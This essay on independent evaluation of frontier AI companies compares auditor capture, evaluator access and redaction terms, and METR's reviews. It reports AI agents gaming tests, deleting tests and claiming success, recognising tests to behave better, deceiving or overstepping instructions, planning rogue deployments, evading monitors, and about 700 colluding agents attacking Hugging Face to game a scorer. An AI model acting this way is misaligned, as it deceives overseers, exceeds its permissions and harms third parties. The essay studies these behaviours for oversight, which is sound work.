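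Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. It may pass the one on payment, since the letter allows a company to pay its evaluator as long as the payment does not depend on the result. METR's free tokens pass for the same reason. The conditions do not cover selection, scope or termination, so an evaluator could meet all of them even if the company had chosen it, confined it to one training run and declined to renew its contract after a harsh report. The letter's conditions are a reasonable minimum, and an outsider can check most of them from public records.

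On funding, Anthropic says that the work was too urgent to wait for a better arrangement and that money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". OpenAI said in September that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, disclose conflicts of interest, and leave the assessors in control of their findings. Reuters later asked both companies about their negotiations with evaluators, in a report that The Indian Express carried as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval rights over full reports. In these answers, neither company rules out evaluators that have other business with it,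 and each still chooses who evaluates it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit from a private firm, which measures emissions and reports them to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In a two-year trial, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan changed this for some plants and not others (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

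The researchers randomly put 233 of 473 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then went back to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the measurements, which is called *back-checking*. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

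Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). Back-checks put the true figure at 59 per cent. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that many auditors had invented a passing number. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The result held among auditors who worked under both systems at the same time, so it did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

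Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely emissions vary between plants). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator once it received accurate figures.

The deterrence condition helps explain the effect. If engineers recheck one reading in five and always expose a false one, an auditor who falsifies a single reading gets away with it 80 per cent of the time. L must therefore be more than four times G to deter the auditor. Random assignment and central payment cut G, because the plant could no longer reward the auditor with next year's business, so a modest penalty was enough. But Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so their trial cannot show how much each would have achieved alone.

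Some of this carries over to AI. A second team can repeat a count of the operations used in A's largest training run from the same records, much as it can repeat a chimney reading. Evaluators can also repeat a capability test if A keeps a copy of the model that was tested. Back-checking a judgement that a model is probably not deceiving its developers would be much harder, because two competent teams may disagree without either being careless. Random assignment needs evaluators who can replace one another, and a biosecurity specialist cannot do Goodfire's job. The plants in Gujarat also faced a regulator that could shut them down, and without one, better reports might have done very little to reduce their emissions.

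Payment is probably the easiest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool their money in an AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start. A pool would stop one company from cutting off an evaluator's income over one report. But if each company still chose its evaluator, the fund would pay whoever the companies preferred. In Gujarat, someone else made the assignments. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy non-profit Fathom, wants governments to license evaluators, and California has already legislated for a registry of AI auditors. Freedman told CNBC that without public oversight, evaluators that depend on the large developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff".

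### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to stationing inspectors permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In the United States, these resident examiners work for public agencies such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which funds supervision through a levy on banks. A bank cannot choose its examiners, refuse them its records or dismiss them, and the agency can order it to change its practices. METR has none of these protections or powers, although it has a desk and a laptop in the same building as the people it assesses.

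It also has fewer people than the teams that examine large banks. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, pointing out that large banks get teams of resident examiners with rotating staff. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase. The comparison is a little unfair, since JPMorgan, with some 260,000 employees, was far larger than Anthropic. Even so, the 65 examiners failed to prevent that year's "London Whale" losses of more than $6 billion in one trading unit. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information about the unit from the OCC, and that the OCC had failed to pursue repeated breaches of the bank's own risk limits.

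Overseers are *captured* when they come to serve the interests of those they oversee. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. The people he interviewed described excessive deference to banks and a fear of speaking up. Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed had placed at Goldman Sachs, said the Fed dismissed her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about the bank. She had secretly recorded meetings, and journalists broadcast excerpts in 2014. The New York Fed denied her account, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether the finding was right. Such cases show how capture might work, but not how common it is.

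*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) came closer to measuring leniency. Many US banks with state charters alternate between federal and state supervisors on a fixed schedule, so both rate the same bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The researchers traced the difference mainly to the states' concern for their local economies and partly to resources, and found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient in order to get jobs in banking. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict. One might expect the opposite if banks had mainly been rewarding leniency. The researchers' explanation is that strict rules make people who understand them more valuable.

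So the evidence that job offers lead to capture is weaker than is often assumed, but whom an examiner answers to matters a good deal. Neither study isolates the effect of working in a bank's offices for years, which is the part of the comparison closest to METR's position.

US agencies try to keep bank examiners from growing too familiar with the banks they supervise. The OCC rotates the lead examiner at a large bank after about five years, and a 2004 law makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they recently supervised. Rotation also loses knowledge, since each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems. If that takes three months, it uses up a quarter of a one-year posting and only a twentieth of a five-year one. Capabilities and staff at an AI company change so fast that five years seems too long, but yearly rotation would burden a small team.

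Banks could also choose their regulator by changing their type of charter. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved in 2007 from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide nearly failed within a year, and Congress abolished the office in 2010. Designers of AI oversight should expect companies to try something similar. If a company can choose among several evaluators to certify that it is keeping a pacing agreement, the evaluators may compete by being lenient.

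### Expertise and distance

Evaluators with no connection to the companies, perhaps the obvious remedy, may lack the expertise for some checks. An accountant with no ties to A could confirm that its electricity bills match its training records, but probably could not tell whether a reinforcement learning task had taught a model to hide its mistakes. Many of the people who could tell learned how at A or one of its competitors, and the companies outbid evaluators for them. Barnes wrote that fundraising limits METR's recruiting, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering".

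Evaluators have started to attract more funding. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which CNBC compares with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the Wharton School, judged the field "not robust enough right now".

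METR's six people at Anthropic are at least 12 per cent of its full-time staff. Placing six at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people, most of the organisation, and leave few for its other work. In the same autumn METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report and, with a colleague from the non-profit Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. Accenture could supply 36 people much more easily, which is the strongest reason for using it despite its other business. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities, but few organisations have both enough staff to share the work and no commercial interest in AI.

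The companies' fear of leaks could make the shortage worse. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also require more evaluators and tie each of them more closely to one company. It would also keep the same people from counting compute at both A and B, although someone who had seen both would be best placed to notice if they counted differently.

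METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. That seems more sensible than excluding everyone who has worked at an AI company, given how few qualified people there are. In Gujarat, the same auditors reported more truthfully once the plants no longer hired and paid them. A former OpenAI researcher whom OpenAI did not choose, does not pay and cannot dismiss may be a more reliable evaluator than an outsider whose contract OpenAI renews every six weeks.

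## What evaluators inside a laboratory may see and publish

Even if a company cannot influence an evaluator, it still decides what the evaluator may see and publish. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced quite different terms for evaluators' access and publication.

Suppose that when someone asks A's newest model to repair software, it sometimes deletes the tests that its repair would fail and then reports success. An evaluator's access determines how much it can find out about this behavior.

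### From queries to conversations

An evaluator with the least access *queries* the model. It sends tasks and reads the answers much as a customer would, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program use another), and measures how often the model cheats. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could query both the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safeguards. Comparing the two versions helps an evaluator distinguish what a model cannot do from what its safeguards stop it from doing.

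Rare behaviour easily escapes these tests. If the model cheats with probability r on each attempt, the chance of seeing it cheat at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who makes 1,000 attempts has only a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 30,000 attempts. The model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

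Access to the model's *reasoning and internals* helps evaluators explain why it cheats. Many models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer, and developers often hide the raw text from customers. OpenAI let METR read it for GPT-5.6 Sol. If A's model wrote that nobody would notice the missing tests, it probably cheated knowingly, whereas a model that mistook the tests for leftover files did not. The written reasoning can omit the real cause, so an evaluator may also need the weights for interpretability work. Neither the reasoning nor the weights show how the model learned to cheat.

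To check a claim about how training shaped a model, the evaluator needs training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saves partway through training. Testing the finished model is not enough, because it could have picked up the same behaviour in several ways. By testing a series of checkpoints, the evaluator might find that cheating rose from 1 to 12 per cent of attempts within one week. It could then read that week's attempts and their scores to see whether the grader had rewarded cheating.

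*Company records* show what A knew and what it did about it. They include incident reports, chip schedules, notes of release decisions and logs of the staff's own use of the model. An evaluator can compare them with A's safety policy, or count how many training runs A carried out, which matters for the cap of 10²⁷ operations. Logs can also help reveal rare behaviour. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would almost certainly appear among 100,000 internal sessions, although somebody would still have to notice it. Reading so much material is also difficult. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

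Records contain only what somebody wrote down, and an evaluator has to know which ones to ask for. *Speaking freely with staff* can reveal what is missing. For example, an engineer might mention that a second training run appears in the schedule under another project's name. Staff speak freely if the evaluator can choose whom to approach, talk to them in private and keep their identity from the employer. Engineers can misremember or hold a grudge, so a careful evaluator checks their remarks against the records.

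Companies give evaluators different combinations of access. For a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to much non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. An announcement that evaluators have "deep access" could refer to either combination.

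### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an evaluator's report need to know how much confidence its conclusions deserve, which depends on more than the evaluator's access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to rate this confidence. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they take less for granted and examine more of the company's systems, procedures and risks.

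AAL-1 corresponds to best practice as of January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of risk across the whole company. AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, and at AAL-4 auditors can rule out "materially significant deception" by the company. Neither of these two levels is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

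An AAL-1 audit of company A might establish how often the version of the model that A supplied cheats. An AAL-2 audit might establish whether A's procedures catch such cheating before staff start to rely on the model. Company B worries that A has supplied a different model or left a training run out of its records. Only an audit near AAL-4 would rule that out, so rivals that distrust each other would want that level of assurance, which nobody can yet provide.

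The scale emphasizes the whole company to avoid what Brundage and colleagues call *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the risk as a whole. A safe model may run on insecure servers, and a model that no customer uses may still cause harm inside the company. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically once those assumptions stop holding. If A retrains its model a week after the audit, the measured rate of cheating may no longer apply.

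More access does not guarantee more assurance. An evaluator with a pass to every building could still miss a deception that a few well-chosen records might reveal. But AAL-2 would be hard to reach from outside, which is part of the case for embedding evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper the research institute GovAI published nine days after Amodei's essay, argues that many risks depend on how developers use and govern models internally, which tests through an external interface cannot show. GovAI recommends that embedded assessments cover at least how companies monitor their AI agents, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether the models are aligned. It also recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for escalating serious concerns.

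### Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's pilots

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A month later, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see the information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

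Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of outside evaluators that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the third tier, including METR's six people, have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

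These six evaluators have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' *architecture* (the design of the networks). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, where the stakes justify it. The six also keep their work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

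OpenAI instead divides the work by subject among four assessors, as described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Apollo Research will test four claims: that training did not give models an incentive for *subversion* (covertly working against their developers), that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first of two stages, OpenAI will give Apollo selected models and checkpoints, training data and test results, records of interventions in training, and access to its monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged. METR will assess the single reinforcement learning run, Transluce will assess the alignment tests, and Goodfire will assess the insides of models during training.

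The table compares the two programmes. Much of the OpenAI column describes Apollo's terms, which are the most detailed that any of the four assessors has published.

| | Anthropic (15 October 2026) | OpenAI (16 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | Six from METR; SecureBio and Accenture's Faculty have more limited roles | Six from Apollo; smaller or unspecified teams from METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
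| **Duration** | Ongoing, under Amodei's commitment | Apollo four months; Transluce six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027; METR one assessment, with a second under discussion |
| **Systems** | METR: company hardware, office space and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, data, test results and monitoring records, according to each assignment |
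| **Staff contact** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as with a colleague working on alignment risks | Apollo and Transluce speak to staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| **Exclusions** | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Apollo: whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons; no assessor can read internal Slack messages |
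| **Redaction** | METR: only in narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may object publicly | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |
| **Publication** | No veto over METR's findings; first-tier evaluators need approval | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally; Goodfire will publish some findings |

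On this evidence, METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to what AAL-2 requires. OpenAI's pilots examine some subjects in depth, but each covers only part of the company's work. They mainly address alignment, one of GovAI's three areas. OpenAI and METR have agreed only provisionally on a broader review of monitoring, and none of the four assignments seems to focus on the permissions OpenAI's agents have.

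If the pilots began when OpenAI announced them, Transluce's six-week pilot ends in late December and Apollo's four-month pilot ends in March, so neither had a final report due by early December.

### How a finding reaches the public

Two contractual terms largely determine what readers learn. A *redaction right* lets a company remove specified information from an evaluator's report. In a *company attestation*, the company formally confirms something an evaluator learned informally, for instance in conversation.

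Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator why the company's model deletes tests. For nine days of training, a faulty grader gave full marks to attempts that deleted them. The team fixed the grader but kept the model, which now writes much of the company's code.

At Anthropic, the engineer could speak to one of METR's six people as she would to a colleague. METR opens the training records and finds that 1,200 of the 40,000 attempts from those nine days earned full marks by deleting tests. It drafts a finding that training rewarded cheating and that the company knowingly kept the result. Anthropic cannot veto the finding, since it concerns a risk and the company's practices, but might require METR to remove the number of attempts and the description of the tasks, if these fall within the agreed categories. METR could then publish the conclusion without saying how often the cheating happened, mark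 what was missing, and say that it considered the removal of the number unjustified.

Suppose the engineer works at OpenAI and approaches Apollo, but is not on the list of approved staff. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, so she may decide to say nothing. If she has already told Apollo what happened, Apollo still cannot publish it on her word. It can look for the nine days in the training data it has, and finding them there would establish the point independently. If OpenAI left that part of the run out of the selected data, Apollo has to ask for an attestation.

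If OpenAI attests that the grader was faulty, Apollo can publish, although OpenAI may still ask it to remove confidential details. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. For example, Apollo might write that it could not determine whether part of the run rewarded subversion, because OpenAI declined to attest to relevant information. An attentive reader would suspect a problem but would not learn about the grader.

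There is a reasonable case for attestation, because staff gossip can be wrong and a company should not have to answer in public for something an evaluator misheard. Attestation also replaces a rumour with a statement for which the company is responsible. But the company can refuse to attest. Suppose one request in five concerns something damaging, and the company refuses 90 per cent of those requests and 30 per cent of the harmless ones. A refusal then raises the chance that the matter is damaging from 20 to 43 per cent, which justifies more suspicion but is well short of proof. If the company refused more of the harmless requests, a refusal would be even weaker evidence.

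OpenAI's earlier terms were stricter. Its communications and legal team had to approve METR's whole post about GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR and Redwood Research then tested OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. If the finding about the grader had come out of that review, readers might not have known that anything was missing, so Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions is an improvement.

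Narrow redaction categories matter only if the company keeps to them, and Anthropic has used redaction heavily elsewhere. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's November report on the speed of AI development at Anthropic, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, accepting that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the cuts included METR's analysis of what might limit the acceleration, and METR said they covered some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk.

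McCandlish's second reason is good, because publishing a faster training method would defeat the purpose of pacing. But readers cannot tell which redactions were made for that reason and which protected Anthropic's business. An evaluator who has seen the unredacted text can help them judge. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and publicly assessed the redactions against four criteria. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary or redacted version, and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator.

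McCandlish stressed that the November report was separate from the embedded programme, so it does not show how Anthropic will apply the new terms. But Anthropic does name compute as an example of commercially sensitive information, and Company B would need the compute figure to check the cap of 10²⁷ operations.

### Altman's pledge and the pilots

On 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also embed independent evaluators with "employee-like access". OpenAI presented the November pilots as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, which thezvi finds plausible. He notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge, and concludes that the pilots do not meet it.

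Critics' main complaint is that assessors have too little contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR, carried by Boise State Public Radio, 2026). She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Most employees would struggle to do their jobs without Slack if they could discuss company business only with approved colleagues.

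Evaluators might learn more from Slack than from formal records, because staff use it to discuss a problem before anyone has decided whether to write a report. In the invented case, the engineers who repaired the grader would probably have argued there about whether to keep the model. A company has good reasons to withhold some messages, such as those containing legal advice or customers' data, but these reasons justify excluding only particular channels.

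Nathan Calvin, an AI policy lawyer whom thezvi quotes, called METR's terms "extremely narrow", though he considers the four projects a reasonable first step. In October METR had asked for more, including an analysis of internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. It wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. It also asked developers in general to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. OpenAI's agreement lets METR choose its own priorities within a single run, so METR could find the faulty grader only if the grader had affected that run.

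OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company would share what it learned to help establish best practices. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that attestation gives them a way to use what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, wrote that the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

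The reply is a fair defense of the pilots. Starting with small assignments is sensible when a mistake could leak the company's most valuable secrets, and Apollo's four claims concern some of the most important risks. But Altman pledged more than a pilot, and Anthropic gave METR much broader access a month earlier despite the lack of standards. OpenAI's planned second engagement with Transluce should include broader access to models and information on release decisions. It will be an early test of whether OpenAI intends to move closer to Altman's pledge.

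### The dismissal of three researchers

Before it announced the pilots, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason, according to thezvi, was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

The three researchers have since criticised the terms of the pilots as a retreat from Altman's pledge, saying that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that during his last week at the company he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. Because Altman had already promised employee-like access, Balesni says he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" and that nobody had a good answer.

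These statements don't show whether the three broke a legitimate rule. A company can dismiss people for leaking secrets and still welcome scrutiny, and dismissed employees have reasons to criticize it. Even so, thezvi expects the dismissals to discourage others from sharing information with outside evaluators. The engineer who knows about the faulty grader might well be on the approved list, but she would still have to judge how much she could say without losing her job.

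## What outside evaluators have found so far

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, according to its list of updates. In these reviews, METR criticises the company's argument. It has also carried out independent assessments, in which it gathers evidence and makes its own estimate of a risk. It also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

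Suppose company A argues in a report that its newest model rarely cheats. A reviewer can tell readers whether the company's evidence supports that claim. An assessor can measure how often the model cheats. An investigator can explain a single incident, such as why the model deleted a customer's files, but that incident would not show how common cheating is.

### Sixteen answers to a survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and that automation of AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields. Models had already reached the top scores on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly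 on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepts the conclusion but finds the evidence for it inadequate. The crucial question put to employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 1 per cent had to give the same answer as one who put it at 45 per cent.

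Five of the 16 first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But employees may feel more pressure to play down a risk in a conversation than in a survey, and Anthropic had followed up only on the answers that implied more risk. The survey's wording might also have encouraged low answers, since one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

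Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) pointed out in the summary of its original review that one of the five had never answered the question directly, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also wanted a larger sample. If one researcher in ten thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19 per cent of the time.

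METR also objected to the argument itself, and a better survey would not have answered that objection. Anthropic had tried to rule out *full* automation, but AI could speed up research dramatically before that point. Progress might become dangerously fast if models wrote all the code and ran and analysed all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 because of evidence from outside the report. The model had been on sale for months without anyone credibly reporting that it had automated a risky field of science, and METR had run its own tests on it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original report.

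In April METR sent Anthropic its original review and a second version that took into account two corrections it expected the company to make. Anthropic would explain that one respondent had not answered directly, and it would add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR dropped two objections in return but kept its overall judgement, because the corrections made the report more accurate without adding evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it redacted nothing.

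### The report on sabotage

METR was more convinced in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic had examined eight ways the model's actions might lead to a later catastrophe, such as planting hidden flaws in code, corrupting the training data of future models, or running copies of itself without permission. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) endorses the company's overall judgement that the risk was "very low but not negligible", and agrees or mostly agrees with its assessment of each of the eight.

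Anthropic's case this time drew on several kinds of evidence, including simulated scenarios, interpretability work and monitoring of real use, and did not depend on any one of them. But METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests, and it criticised the use of a small staff survey to show what the model could not do.

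Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private. METR learned that an automated scan of training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed on 4 per cent of them. Anthropic had checked those tasks by hand, which largely reassured METR. The company also disclosed methodological problems in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. These problems probably made the model look more capable than it was, but they also led METR to expect uncaught errors in the other experiments.

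METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Evaluators have no such record for models that a company uses only internally, so they will have to rely more on tests for those models.

### When a model recognises a test

METR disagreed with the sabotage report mainly about *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. Anthropic had relied on invented scenarios, including *honeypots*, which give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. METR thought Anthropic should have analysed in much more depth whether Opus 4.6 recognised these scenarios as tests and behaved better because of it.

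Models can often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts of both and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. The human baseline was 0.92.

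Models also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to covertly break rules or withhold information, and its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and by varying this awareness the researchers found that it reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model believes the situation is real. In early 2026 Apollo Research tried out Opus 4.6 before its release and found no egregious misalignment. But because the model remarked so often on being in a test, Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments.

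Suppose 10 per cent of models have a dangerous hidden tendency, a test exposes it 80 per cent of the time if the model does not recognise the test, and harmless models always pass. If no dangerous model recognises the test, a clean result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 to about 2 per cent. If dangerous models recognise the test 70 per cent of the time and behave well whenever they do, the test exposes only 24 per cent of them, and a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8 per cent.

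Evaluators can reduce the problem by studying what models do in ordinary work, where they have less reason to suspect a test.

### Four companies at once

METR took this approach in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May. It examined the most capable internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had in February and March. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the organization gave little weight to tests of how models behave in synthetic scenarios. Instead, it collected real incidents from public documents and private company reports, and added cases of cheating from its own tasks.

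METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but had no editorial control. Between February and April, METR also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI tools at work. That is far more than the 16 in Anthropic's sample, but even a large sample of people may misjudge how AI affects their own work.

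METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could set up a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

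The agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain lasting power.

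The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the systems varied in quality. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses in its monitoring and found several, although METR judged that it would be very hard for current models to defeat the monitors. METR also thought that reading the models' written reasoning would probably reveal harmful plans, because the models needed it for difficult work. METR based this judgement partly on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. An evaluator would need training records to confirm those statements.

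The Frontier Risk Report is the broadest of these assessments. METR thinks repeating it periodically would reveal more about misalignment than assessing one model at each public release. But the report's main finding concerns agents at AI companies in general, so company B could learn little about company A from it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

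*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the attack on Hugging Face to the agents' search for ways to pass impossible tasks. The agents worked out the flags within hours, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on a check of how the flags were obtained, so the flags alone would have been enough to pass.

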